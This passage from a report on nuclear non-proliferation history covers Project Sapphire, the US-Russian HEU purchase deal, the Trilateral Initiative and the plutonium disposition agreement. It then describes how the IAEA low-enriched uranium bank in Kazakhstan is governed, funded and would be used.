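The storage of Japan's plutonium abroad is the closest existing arrangement to what the experts of 1978 had in mind, although it resulted from reprocessing contracts. More than three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is in Britain and France, where a future Japanese government could not seize it for weapons. However, the custodians are two nuclear-weapon states, not an international body. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) reports that in 2025 about 1.3 tonnes of the plutonium in France went to Japan as MOX fuel for two reactors at Takahama. That left 34.5 tonnes abroad and 9.9 tonnes in Japan at the end of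 the year.

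## Who took the fissile material given up after the Cold War?

The United States bought most of the fissile material given up after the Cold War. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the US government flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, and an American company bought reactor fuel that Russia had made from another 500 tonnes. The IAEA took none of this uranium and was at most an inspector. The IAEA, Russia and the United States also worked out how the agency could verify secret weapons material, but never used the method. An agreement to dispose of 34 tonnes each of American and Russian plutonium stalled, and Russia withdrew from it in 2025.

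### Project Sapphire

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan had made HEU fuel for a secret class of Soviet submarine, and the leftover material was still in its warehouse when Kazakhstan became independent. Kassenova (2022) writes in *Project Sapphire* that the government had decided against nuclear weapons and had no use for the uranium. It was also about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require it to open the plant to IAEA inspectors. In September 1993 the plant's director quietly approached an American diplomat, Andy Weber. Three months later Weber received a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos."

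Some American officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, which would spare the United States the legal and logistical trouble, but Russian leaders showed no interest. Laumulin reports in *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (1995) that Russia refused to buy it, calling it "nuclear waste". The Russian atomic energy ministry said Ulba should have held less than 200 kg of such material. Either the ministry did not know what was there or, as Laumulin suspects, it was trying to save face.

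A team of 31 Americans arrived in Kazakhstan in October 1994. The declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report* lists roughly 2,200 kg of metal chunks, oxide pellets, alloy rods and residues, which the team found in 1,032 containers. They repacked the material in four weeks, and two transport aircraft flew it to the United States on 20 and 21 November. The report puts the uranium-235 content at roughly 600 kg and Laumulin puts it at 558 kg, equal to between 22 and 24 IAEA significant quantities.

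Kazakhstan sold the uranium and kept no right to reclaim it. The US government stored it at its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, under IAEA safeguards. At the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994), Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the shipment amounted to 0.11% of what Oak Ridge could hold, so the site needed no extra staff. A contractor later diluted the uranium for sale as reactor fuel, and the proceeds went to the US Treasury.

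Neither government published the price. *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives estimates of $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods. The goods included 102 computers, 20 cameras, four buses and medical supplies. Laumulin gives a range of $15 million to $30 million, while a Pentagon source cited in Time's *Arms Control* put the total at about $100 million. The sources may have been counting different things, since the United States was also paying Kazakhstan to dismantle Soviet weapons sites. Even $100 million is a modest price for enough uranium to make more than 20 bombs.

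Defense Secretary William Perry told reporters the situation was "probably one of a kind". RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that the IAEA has since located its fuel reserve at Ulba, and that Kazakhstan offered in 2026 to store Iran's uranium there.

### Diluting 500 tonnes of Russian uranium

Under the US-Russian HEU Purchase Agreement of February 1993, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled weapons into reactor fuel over 20 years, and the United States would buy the fuel. The agreement covered more than 800 times as much uranium as Project Sapphire. Pavlov and Rybachenkov (2013), in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, estimated that the HEU was enough for 20,000 warheads. Tenex, a Russian state company, sold the fuel to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the US government owned until privatising it in 1998. The last shipment arrived in Baltimore in December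 2013, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013).

Russia insisted on doing the dilution at home because the exact composition of its weapons uranium was secret. The work also kept its nuclear plants busy. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, gives the figures for a typical year:

30 tonnes at 90% uranium-235 + 885 tonnes at 1.5% = 915 tonnes at 4.4%

The plants diluted the weapons uranium with uranium enriched to 1.5%, which they made by re-enriching waste from earlier production. Natural uranium would have left too much of other isotopes in the fuel, including the highly radioactive uranium-234. Re-enriching the waste took about 4 million units of enrichment work a year, while the fuel produced each year contained 5.5 million. Timbie, a State Department adviser, concedes that this was an inefficient way to make fuel and made sense only for getting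 rid of weapons material.

Russia had enrichment plants and could in principle have reversed the dilution until the fuel was in America, where power stations burned it.

The two governments monitored each other. The Americans had to be sure they were not paying for ordinary fuel that had never been in a weapon, so they visited the Russian plants and clamped instruments to the outside of the pipes to measure the enrichment and flow of the uranium. Russian monitors could visit USEC's plant and the five American factories that made the fuel.

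Payment caused far more trouble than verification. Utilities usually buy enriched uranium in two parts, the natural uranium and the work of enriching it. American uranium producers had brought a trade case against cheap Soviet imports, and the settlement allowed unrestricted imports of only the enrichment part of the Russian fuel. So when deliveries began in 1995, Russia received about two-thirds of their value, while unsold natural uranium piled up at USEC. By the end of 1998 Russian shipments were 9 tonnes of HEU behind schedule, and Pavlov and Rybachenkov recall that the programme nearly collapsed.

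A settlement in March 1999 rescued the deal. The US government paid $325 million for two years' worth of the natural uranium and agreed to keep it off the market for a decade. Three Western companies received an option on most of the later uranium, and Russia could take home whatever they did not buy. In 2000, a Swiss trading company, Noga, sued Russia in American courts over an old debt. Russia feared that Noga would seize the payments and the uranium, and stopped shipping until the US president issued an order protecting them.

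Many Russians thought the price too low. In January 1994 the atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, suggested to American officials that the United States was exploiting Russia's situation, according to a US cable described by the National Security Archive (2014). At a parliamentary hearing in 1999, nationalist members wanted Russia to withdraw from the agreement. Rybachenkov, who represented the Foreign Ministry there, replied that Russia would still have an estimated 700 tonnes of HEU and that its nuclear industry needed the money. That year the sales supplied almost 3% of Russia's federal revenue. Over the whole period they may have brought in $17 billion, compared with the $12 billion the parties had expected.

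The deal also helped disarm Ukraine, which wanted compensation for the uranium in 1,900 strategic warheads it was sending to Russia. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance in diluted uranium.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the information barrier

The IAEA had a larger role in a plan for material that its owners would keep. In 1993 the United States placed 10 tonnes of HEU and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards, but it could withdraw them at will. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which the agency, Russia and the United States began in 1996, the two countries would permanently submit surplus weapons material to IAEA inspection. They could choose what to submit and when, but they could never use it for weapons again.

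Much of this material was still in weapon parts, whose shape and composition were secret. Converting it to plain oxide before inspection would have taken decades. Ordinary safeguards measurements would have revealed the secrets, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build a bomb. The three parties looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret, but found none. They decided instead to let the instruments measure freely and to hide the readings with equipment called an information barrier.

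For plutonium, the check would work as follows:

1. Staff place a closed container inside a shielded measuring system.
2. A gamma-ray detector establishes whether it contains plutonium, and whether there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as there is in Russian and American weapons.
3. A neutron counter, combined with the gamma-ray data, gives the mass, and a computer compares it with an agreed minimum.
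4. The inspector sees only "pass" or "fail" for each test. If anyone opens the enclosure, the system shuts down.

Suppose the minimum is 2 kg and the container holds 4 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees three passes, the same result that 3 kg or 5 kg would give. The inspector learns that the container holds at least 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, but learns nothing about its shape or exact mass. The agency then seals and tracks the container.

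The host country would have to build the machine and certify that it leaked nothing, so the IAEA needed a way to check that it did not show "pass" for an empty box. The plan was to test it with reference samples, some of which should fail, but a dishonest host might build a machine that worked correctly only during tests. Shea (2001), who headed the agency's office for the project, called this authentication its most challenging task.

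The negotiators also accepted a much coarser standard than ordinary safeguards. They designed their sampling to detect a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock. For 34 tonnes of plutonium, that is 340 kg, or 42 significant quantities, which would be far too lax in a country without nuclear weapons. The standard was easier to defend in countries that still had thousands of warheads, where that much plutonium would not change the military balance.

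By November 2001 Russia and the United States had almost agreed on a model text, and they had chosen storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and closed it, leaving each country to sign its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. In a later account, *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea blames politics. He says the new Bush administration rejected a disarmament agenda that included the project, Putin's government was less supportive than Yeltsin's, and a separate plutonium agreement had drawn attention away. Politics probably did end the project, but his 2001 report shows that nobody had committed money for the inspections either.

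### The plutonium agreement of 2000

Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, about 4,250 significant quantities. Each would keep its own plutonium and turn it into mixed-oxide fuel for reactors. In 2001, Shea estimated that the work would take about 20 years and cost the United States $6.6 billion and Russia about $2 billion. The funding was still unsettled at the time.

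The United States later gave up on turning the plutonium into fuel. In 2016 it authorised "dilute and dispose", which meant mixing the plutonium with other material and burying it in New Mexico. This does not change the plutonium's isotopes, so a government could in principle dig up the mixture and recover the plutonium. The agreement required Russia's consent to a change of method, but Washington went ahead without it. Russia suspended its participation in October 2016. President Putin's decree referred to unfriendly American actions, but IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) attributes the suspension largely to the dispute over the method.

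Russia formally withdrew from the agreement in October 2025. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium* dates the agreement's entry into force to July 2011, but IPFM argues that it never took effect because Russia never officially published its ratification law. Putin's 2016 decree also barred any military use of the plutonium. The withdrawal law does not mention that ban, so the ban apparently still stands, though Putin could revoke it by decree.

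By then the United States had changed course again. In May 2025 an executive order ended the dilute and dispose program, which a government watchdog had expected to cost about $19 billion, according to Latitude Media. IPFM's *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) reports that the department instead offered 19.7 tonnes of plutonium for reactor fuel to companies that would pay for the processing. In June 2026 the department was negotiating with five of them, according to its *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026).

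### Why the uranium moved and the plutonium did not

| | Amount | Who would hold it | What the owner received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sapphire | About 600 kg of HEU | The US government, with IAEA inspection | Cash and goods, $10 million to $100 million | Completed in 1994 |
| HEU Purchase Agreement | 500 t of HEU | USEC, then American utilities | Up to $17 billion | Completed in 2013 |
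| Trilateral Initiative | Never settled | The owners, with IAEA inspection | No payment | Closed in 2002, unused |
| Plutonium agreement | 34 t on each side | The owners | A bill of billions of dollars | Suspended in 2016; Russia withdrew in 2025 |

Money explains most of the difference. Russia received up to $34,000 for each kilogram of HEU, while the United States expected to spend about $194,000 to dispose of each kilogram of plutonium. The best evidence comes from the uranium deal, in which the two governments and the material stayed the same. Deliveries fell behind when Russia stopped receiving full value and resumed after the 1999 settlement.

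The deal also avoided the question of who had to take the first risk, which the negotiators of 1946 had been unable to settle. Russia was to be paid for each shipment, so if the deal had broken down after five years, neither side would have lost much.

A willing buyer mattered too, but an ordinary market would not have been enough, because the two governments often had to step in. Pavlov and Rybachenkov understate this when they call the agreement "essentially a mutually advantageous commercial deal". When market prices fell in 1999, for example, USEC asked for compensation. The US government interviewed candidates to replace USEC, and USEC dropped the request.

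The plutonium plan also aimed to be irreversible, and the Trilateral Initiative would have made inspection permanent, so irreversibility does not clearly set dilution apart. Dilution had the more practical advantage that once a reactor had burned the fuel, nobody had to guard the HEU or agree on a rule for releasing it. The Trilateral Initiative would have needed inspectors and a budget indefinitely.

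Russia's weakness in the early 1990s helps explain why it signed the uranium deal, but it explains less well why Russia kept delivering until 2013, long after its finances had recovered. Russia did refuse to extend the deal, saying its own nuclear industry would need the remaining surplus. Kazakhstan was also weak, but it had already decided it did not want the uranium. Neither country gave up material it considered necessary for its defence.

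Kazakhstan could have offered its uranium to the IAEA, but the two would have had to agree on terms. The agency had no depot, no money to buy the uranium and no plant to dilute it, while the United States could provide all three.

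## How does the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan work?

The IAEA fuel bank is a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that the agency owns and keeps at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. If a member state loses the fuel supply for a power reactor and cannot get uranium anywhere else, it can ask to buy some from the agency. Kazakhstan operates, guards and regulates the store. The bank has been full since December 2019, and no country is known to have asked for any of the uranium.

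### What the bank holds

The bank keeps its uranium in sixty steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound with fluorine that is a waxy solid in storage and turns to gas when heated. The compound does not deteriorate, according to Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, and storing it produces no waste.

The 90 tonnes is the weight of the uranium alone, though published descriptions disagree on this. The audited accounts in the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) list 63.1 tonnes of uranium at 4.95% enrichment and 27.1 tonnes at 1.6%. With the fluorine, the cylinders hold about 133 tonnes. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* instead describes the stock as 90 tonnes of hexafluoride, which would contain only 61 tonnes of uranium, because uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of hexafluoride. The number of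 cylinders also supports the higher total, since each can take up to about 2.3 tonnes of hexafluoride and 60 of them would be a third empty if they held only 90 tonnes.

The bank's uranium is typically enough for the first full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or for three reloads, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Operators replace only part of the fuel at a time, so three reloads would keep a reactor running for at least three years. The IAEA compares that to the electricity use of a large city. Rauf counted more than 380 reloads a year on the world market, so the bank holds less than 1% of annual supply.

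Reactors differ in the enrichment they need, and a fuel maker can mix the bank's two grades, 4.95% and 1.6%, to get any level in between. For example, a reload of 25 tonnes of uranium at 4.4% would take 20.9 tonnes of the higher grade and 4.1 tonnes of the lower. Three such reloads would use nearly all the higher grade and leave about 15 tonnes of the lower.

The stock contains about 3,560 kg of uranium-235, or 47 of the IAEA's significant quantities for LEU.

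### What the IAEA owns and what Kazakhstan controls

The IAEA and Kazakhstan took nearly three and a half years to negotiate the host state agreement. Rauf blames the agency's demands and inexperience on both sides. The agency's Board of Governors approved the text in June 2015, the two parties signed it that August, and it took effect on 31 January 2017, according to the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017). A technical agreement with the Kazakh energy ministry and a contract with Ulba set out the details.

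The full terms are in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016). They divide rights and duties as follows.

| | IAEA | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owns the uranium and the cylinders, which nobody may search, confiscate or expropriate | Provides the building for the agency's exclusive use |
| Access | Its staff may enter at any time, and it may add its own locks and seals | May escort the agency's staff; needs the Director General's consent to enter, with three exceptions |
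| Safety and security | May install monitoring equipment and send review missions | Regulates the store, licenses the operator and supplies the guards |
| Exports | May ship its uranium free of export bans and duties | Gets a list of the goods 90 days ahead and the route 30 days ahead |
| Costs | Pays for uranium, equipment, shipping and its own staff, plus €1 a year for storage | Pays for electricity, heating, offices and local staff |
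| Liability | Answers for harm its own staff cause, except nuclear damage | Answers for its officials and the operator, and is the responsible state for nuclear damage |

The three exceptions cover regulatory inspections, the operator's contracted work and emergencies. Rauf mentions only emergencies, which makes the agency's control sound tighter than it is. Ulba's workers routinely handle the cylinders, and the agency relies on the operator to record and report each visit.

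Kazakh law applies to the bank unless the agreement says otherwise. If Ulba closed or failed to do its job, Kazakhstan would have to make sure someone else did it. Disputes go to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and the third by the first two.

None of this would physically stop a Kazakh government that decided to keep the uranium, since the guards are its own. But the risk that it would use the uranium for weapons is small. Rauf's 2015 survey of countries with enrichment plants did not include Kazakhstan, which sends its own uranium to Russia for enrichment. A bank of plutonium or highly enriched uranium under the same agreement would be far more dangerous.

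A blocked export is a more realistic danger to a supply reserve than theft. The agreement rules out export restrictions and requires Kazakhstan to complete the formalities as quickly as possible. But it also bars the agency from selling its imported property inside Kazakhstan without the government's consent. Rauf expected buyers to take ownership at the Ulba plant, so that they would bear the risks of transport instead of the agency. On a plain reading, a sale on those terms would need Kazakhstan's consent.

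The host state agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives a year's notice. The first term ends on 31 January 2027, so the deadline to stop the renewal passed in January 2026. Either side can also end the agreement on a year's notice after a serious breach by the other. If a breach by Kazakhstan forced the bank to move abroad, Kazakhstan would pay for the move.

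The agreement also limits the bank to 60 cylinders of uranium enriched to no more than 4.95%. The bank is already full, so it could not simply take the Iranian uranium that Kazakhstan offered in 2026 to store.

### Transit and the deliveries of 2019

Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the nearest seaport, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail, so the agency needed neighbouring countries to let the uranium through. In June 2015 it signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Rauf reports that the agreement obliges Rosatom to ensure safe and timely delivery and exempts the uranium from Russian restrictions, taxes and any other interference. The agency later signed a transit agreement with China, which gives it a second route out.

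Countries that export nuclear material usually keep a right to approve its transfer to anyone else, and some suppliers wanted to keep that right over uranium in the bank. The agency's staff objected that a reserve would reassure nobody if a supplier could veto a sale, and they insisted on buying only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. However, the model contract that the Board approved in 2009 makes each sale subject to the agency's obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. If the agency ever accepted a supplier's conditions, that wording could allow them to restrict sales.

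After an open tender in 2018, the agency chose two suppliers, the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's state uranium company, Kazatomprom. The purchase was the largest in the agency's history. Orano's 32 cylinders arrived in October 2019 after a journey of more than four weeks by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Ulba. In December, Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 cylinders by train from the Russian plant that had enriched its uranium.

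Marta Ferrari, the official in charge, said the first delivery gave the agency confidence that it could use the same route to supply a country in need, according to AKIpress' *IAEA LEU Bank becomes operational with delivery of low enriched uranium* (2019). But both deliveries crossed Russia, so neither tested the route through China. A country that had lost its fuel supply over a dispute with Russia would have good reason to want that route tested.

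### A withdrawal, step by step

Suppose a country has one 1,000-megawatt reactor, and its foreign supplier stops deliveries for political reasons. The bank is a last resort, so the country can apply only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, spoke of a "non-commercial disruption" in the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, which suggests that a high price or an ordinary contract dispute would not qualify.

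The country must also pass three tests related to safeguards, which the IAEA sets out:

- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind that covers all its peaceful nuclear material, and the agreement will apply to the uranium it receives.
- The agency's latest annual safeguards report found that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board of Governors is not considering any problem with safeguards in that country.

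The first test excludes India, Israel and Pakistan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), one of the bank's donors, notes that a country does not need an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The Board's 2010 decision also does not require a country to give up its right to enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

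The Director General decides whether the country meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed. The Board does not vote on the request, so the applicant does not need the support of a majority of governments. Politics can still affect eligibility under the third condition, because governments on the Board can make a country ineligible by taking up a safeguards problem. NTI adds that countries the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may not see the Director General as neutral.

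If the Director General approves, the country signs a supply agreement. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply. It may not enrich the uranium further, pass it on or reprocess the used fuel without the agency's consent. The controls also cover any plutonium that forms in the reactor. The country must meet the agency's standards for safety and physical protection, and it accepts liability for nuclear accidents once the uranium leaves the bank. Violations can be referred to the UN Security Council. Rauf judges these conditions stricter than any country's export controls.

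The country then pays, before any uranium leaves the store. It pays what it will cost the agency to replace the uranium, not what the agency originally paid. For the 25-tonne reload described earlier, the uranium would have cost about €94 million at December 2024 market prices, while the agency had bought the same amount for about €17 million. Charging the replacement cost keeps the bank from undercutting commercial suppliers and lets it restock, but it doesn't protect buyers from a price shock, and a poor country in a crisis would have to find the money before it got any fuel.

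Ulba then prepares the cylinders and sends them out by train. The IAEA has to give Kazakhstan a list of the goods 90 days before the export, though it could do this while the buying country was still arranging payment. Judging by Orano's delivery, the journey could take another month or more.

The cylinders go to a fuel fabrication plant, not to the reactor. The plant converts the uranium hexafluoride into uranium dioxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, bakes them, and seals them in metal rods, which it bundles to fit a particular reactor design. The bank does not guarantee this work, so a country cut off by its usual fuel maker would need another company that can make fuel for the same reactor. The reactor would also need enough fuel on hand to last through the notice period, shipping and manufacturing.

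Finally, the agency uses the payment to buy uranium and refill the bank. Until the new uranium arrives, other countries can draw only on what is left, so the bank could not supply two reactors that each needed a full core.

### Running costs, safety and use

The bank is cheap to run. According to the IAEA's accounts, the bank spent €618,000 in 2023 and €674,000 in 2024, when staff accounted for €304,000. These figures exclude the storage costs that Kazakhstan pays. The bank's investments earned €643,000 in 2024, covering almost all of that year's spending.

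The bank's net assets at the end of 2024 were €71.6 million, of which €55.1 million was the uranium at its purchase price. The other €16.5 million would last more than 20 years at the 2024 rate of spending, even without interest. The uranium was worth about €299 million at market prices, more than five times what the agency had paid. Net assets fell by €7.7 million during 2024 even though the bank ran a small surplus. The most likely explanation is that the agency returned unused money to donors, since it records such refunds separately from expenses.

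Most of the work of running the bank is maintenance. The agency must have the cylinders recertified at set intervals, because uranium could not be shipped promptly in a cylinder that no longer met international transport standards. In early September 2025, three agency staff and three outside experts reviewed the bank's safety and physical security. They studied documents, walked through the site and discussed their findings with Ulba, the National Guard and the Kazakh nuclear regulator. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that the team found all the necessary measures in place and recommended some improvements, which it does not list. Because this is the operator's own summary, it is better evidence that the review took place than that the remaining problems were minor.

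Ulba has said that nobody has requested uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The accounts support this, giving the stock the same value at the end of 2023 and 2024, with all 60 cylinders in place. The agency has shown that it can buy uranium, bring it to Kazakhstan and look after it, but it has yet to approve a request, ship uranium out or refill the bank.

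## Why was the fuel bank built, and has it changed what states do?

The fuel bank's founders wanted to give countries with nuclear power less reason to build their own enrichment plants. The bank grew out of a more ambitious 2003 proposal by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, to allow enrichment only in multinational plants. Developing countries resisted proposals that required customers to give up enrichment. The bank does not require this, and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved it in December 2010 with no votes against. There is little sign that it has changed any government's plans. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine unsettled the fuel trade after 2022, buyers turned to other companies and did not use the bank.

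### From multinational plants to a backup supply

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state build an enrichment plant, learn to run it and then withdraw from the treaty. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a June 2004 staff paper, listed this among the dangers that prompted ElBaradei's proposal. He wanted civil programmes to produce and process separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in plants under multinational control, with an assured supply of fuel for the plants' customers. He also called for reactor systems that avoid weapon-usable material and shared arrangements for nuclear waste. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, written in about 2012, he wanted the system to include nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the treaty.

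The staff paper described a similar proposal from the 1970s for an international authority to guarantee fuel to treaty members that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The plan failed partly because uranium was plentiful and partly because states would not give up the technology.

ElBaradei appointed a group of experts. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), considered guaranteeing fuel supplies, converting national plants to shared ownership, and building new joint plants. Joint ownership already worked in Europe. Urenco was a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and supplied the foreign partners that had helped pay for the plant.

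The experts also found two reasons to expect limited enthusiasm. First, the market was working well. In two years, one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. Second, a binding rule against national enrichment would change the bargain in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The experts thought states without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to all states and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps to disarm. They recommended voluntary arrangements instead, in which customers would renounce enrichment and reprocessing at least while their supply contracts lasted.

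By 2008 there were twelve proposals, which *Fuel for Thought* (Rauf and Vovchok, 2008) presented as part of a sequence. The first step was to assure the supply of fuel, the second to put new enrichment and reprocessing plants under multilateral control, and the third to convert existing plants to multilateral control. The fuel bank belongs to the first step, and governments have not taken the other two.

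### What the schemes asked users to give up

In February 2004, US President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the 40 countries that then coordinated their nuclear exports, to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a working plant. Countries that had plants would have kept them. Exporters would have guaranteed fuel at reasonable cost to states that renounced both technologies.

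The Congressional Research Service calls this the only proposal that explicitly asked countries to "renounce" the technologies, but others came close. The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a 2006 US initiative, offered reliable fuel to countries that agreed to forgo them. The same year, six supplier governments proposed to fill in for one another if a customer lost its supply for political reasons, provided the customer was not pursuing the technologies itself. Japan was uneasy about the implied denial of a right and suggested an early-warning system, in which the IAEA would collect information on spare capacity and arrange help before deliveries stopped.

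In 2007, Germany proposed building an enrichment plant to give customers a new supplier. The plant would be on extraterritorial land, where the host state's ordinary jurisdiction would not apply. A consortium would run it as a business, and the IAEA would decide whether to release the fuel. Germany argued that a neutral, competitive supplier would make it harder for a state to justify a new plant on commercial grounds, but it did not ask any state to stop enriching.

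Three governments set up backup arrangements of their own:

- **Russia** set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia and pays for its storage and safeguards. If the IAEA approves a request, Russia delivers the uranium to St Petersburg. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, explains that ownership passes there to the agency and immediately on to the customer, which has paid in advance.
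- **Britain** set aside no uranium. Its Nuclear Fuel Assurance, in effect since March 2011, promises that the government will block exports of enrichment services only if the customer breaks its non-proliferation obligations.
- **The United States** had contractors dilute 17.4 tonnes of surplus HEU into about 290 tonnes of LEU. They were to sell some of it to pay for the work, leaving a reserve of about 230 tonnes. The American Assured Fuel Supply opened in August 2011 to both domestic and foreign power plants, at market prices.

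| Scheme | What must the user give up? | What became of it? |
|---|---|---|
| ElBaradei's proposal, 2003 | National control of civil enrichment and reprocessing, in every country | Not adopted |
| Bush's proposal, 2004 | Enrichment and reprocessing, if the state has no working plant | Suppliers agreed on stricter export criteria in 2011 |
| IAEA guarantee in the experts' report, 2005 | Enrichment and reprocessing, at least during the supply contract | Led to milder schemes |
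| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, 2006 | Enrichment and reprocessing | Renamed in 2010, with a promise that members would give up no rights |
| Six suppliers' concept, 2006 | Any current pursuit of enrichment or reprocessing | Reserves followed, on other terms |
| German enrichment site, 2007 | No right to enrich; the IAEA controls release | Never built |
| Russian reserve at Angarsk | No right to enrich; full safeguards required | Opened in 2010 |
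| British assurance | No right to enrich; good non-proliferation record required | In effect since 2011 |
| American reserve | At first, enrichment and reprocessing; later, US consent needed to enrich or reprocess the fuel supplied | Opened in 2011 |
| IAEA fuel bank | No right to enrich; full safeguards required | Approved in 2010, full in 2019 |

The schemes that went ahead placed few conditions on their users but did little to stop a state from enriching uranium. A country can buy from the Russian reserve or the IAEA bank and still build its own enrichment plant. Mild terms were not enough for a scheme to succeed, since the German plan had them but also needed a host, investors and customers for a new plant.

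### The Article IV objection

ElBaradei's staff brought the IAEA bank, the Russian reserve and the German plan to the Board in June 2009. Some developing countries rejected the proposal to negotiate the details in time for a September decision. India reportedly led the opposition, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. When Russia put its reserve to a vote in November, 23 of the Board's 35 members supported it, eight opposed it and three abstained. A diplomat told Horner that those who withheld support feared the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights".

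The text of the Russian plan required no renunciation, so these governments worried mainly about what might follow. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise* describes a fear that a bank could be used to press developing countries to buy all their fuel abroad. The fear had some basis, because Bush had proposed almost exactly that exchange five years earlier. Some members also objected to discouraging any peaceful technology for its "alleged 'sensitivity'", and the IAEA's staff replied that the Board had already listed enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive.

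The legal argument was sound. The experts of 2005 had concluded that the treaty does not stop a member in good standing from running every stage of the fuel cycle itself. But a later government could use a lawful plant to make weapon material. Corey Hinderstein, a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), made this point to the Arms Control Association and added that each new owner of the technology might also export it.

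The bank's designers settled the dispute by conceding that states could buy from it without renouncing a national fuel cycle. The document that went to the Board in November 2010 said that a right to buy from the reserve "shall not require giving up the right" to such a cycle, so the reserve would be an extra option for members. This went further than NTI, the bank's first donor, had planned. When Holgate presented NTI's offer in 2006, she described a reserve for nations that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel and had no enrichment plants, but the final conditions do not exclude states that enrich uranium.

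### The money and the vote

NTI made its offer in September 2006, with $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, one of its advisers. The offer required that, within two years, the IAEA approve the reserve and member states contribute another $100 million or the equivalent in uranium. NTI later granted three one-year extensions.

The United States gave $49.5 million, after a general budget cut reduced the $50 million Congress had approved. Norway pledged $5 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and the European Union up to €25 million. Kuwait's $10 million completed the match in March 2009. Kazakhstan later added $400,000 and support in kind, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. None of the money came from the IAEA's regular budget, which avoided an annual argument among member states. In January 2010, IAEA staff expected $150 million to pay for the purchase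 and delivery of 60 to 80 tonnes of uranium, but the agency eventually bought 90 tonnes.

The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none. None of the eight countries that had opposed the Russian reserve at Angarsk a year earlier voted for the bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. Ecuador and Tunisia also abstained. A European diplomat attributed the result to the more favourable membership and American lobbying.

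India and Kenya switched from abstaining to voting in favour. India said it wanted to take part as a supplier, and the bank's safeguards conditions exclude it as a customer. An American official acknowledged that the United States cared most about preventing proliferation, but that other supporters had different reasons and some saw the bank as an insurance policy. The vote therefore showed that governments would accept a reserve, but it gave very little evidence of whether they would forgo enrichment.

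Iran, which was not on the Board, called the bank "a new problem", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*. Iran was unlikely to be able to use the bank while its safeguards record was in dispute.

### Is a reserve useful if nobody uses it?

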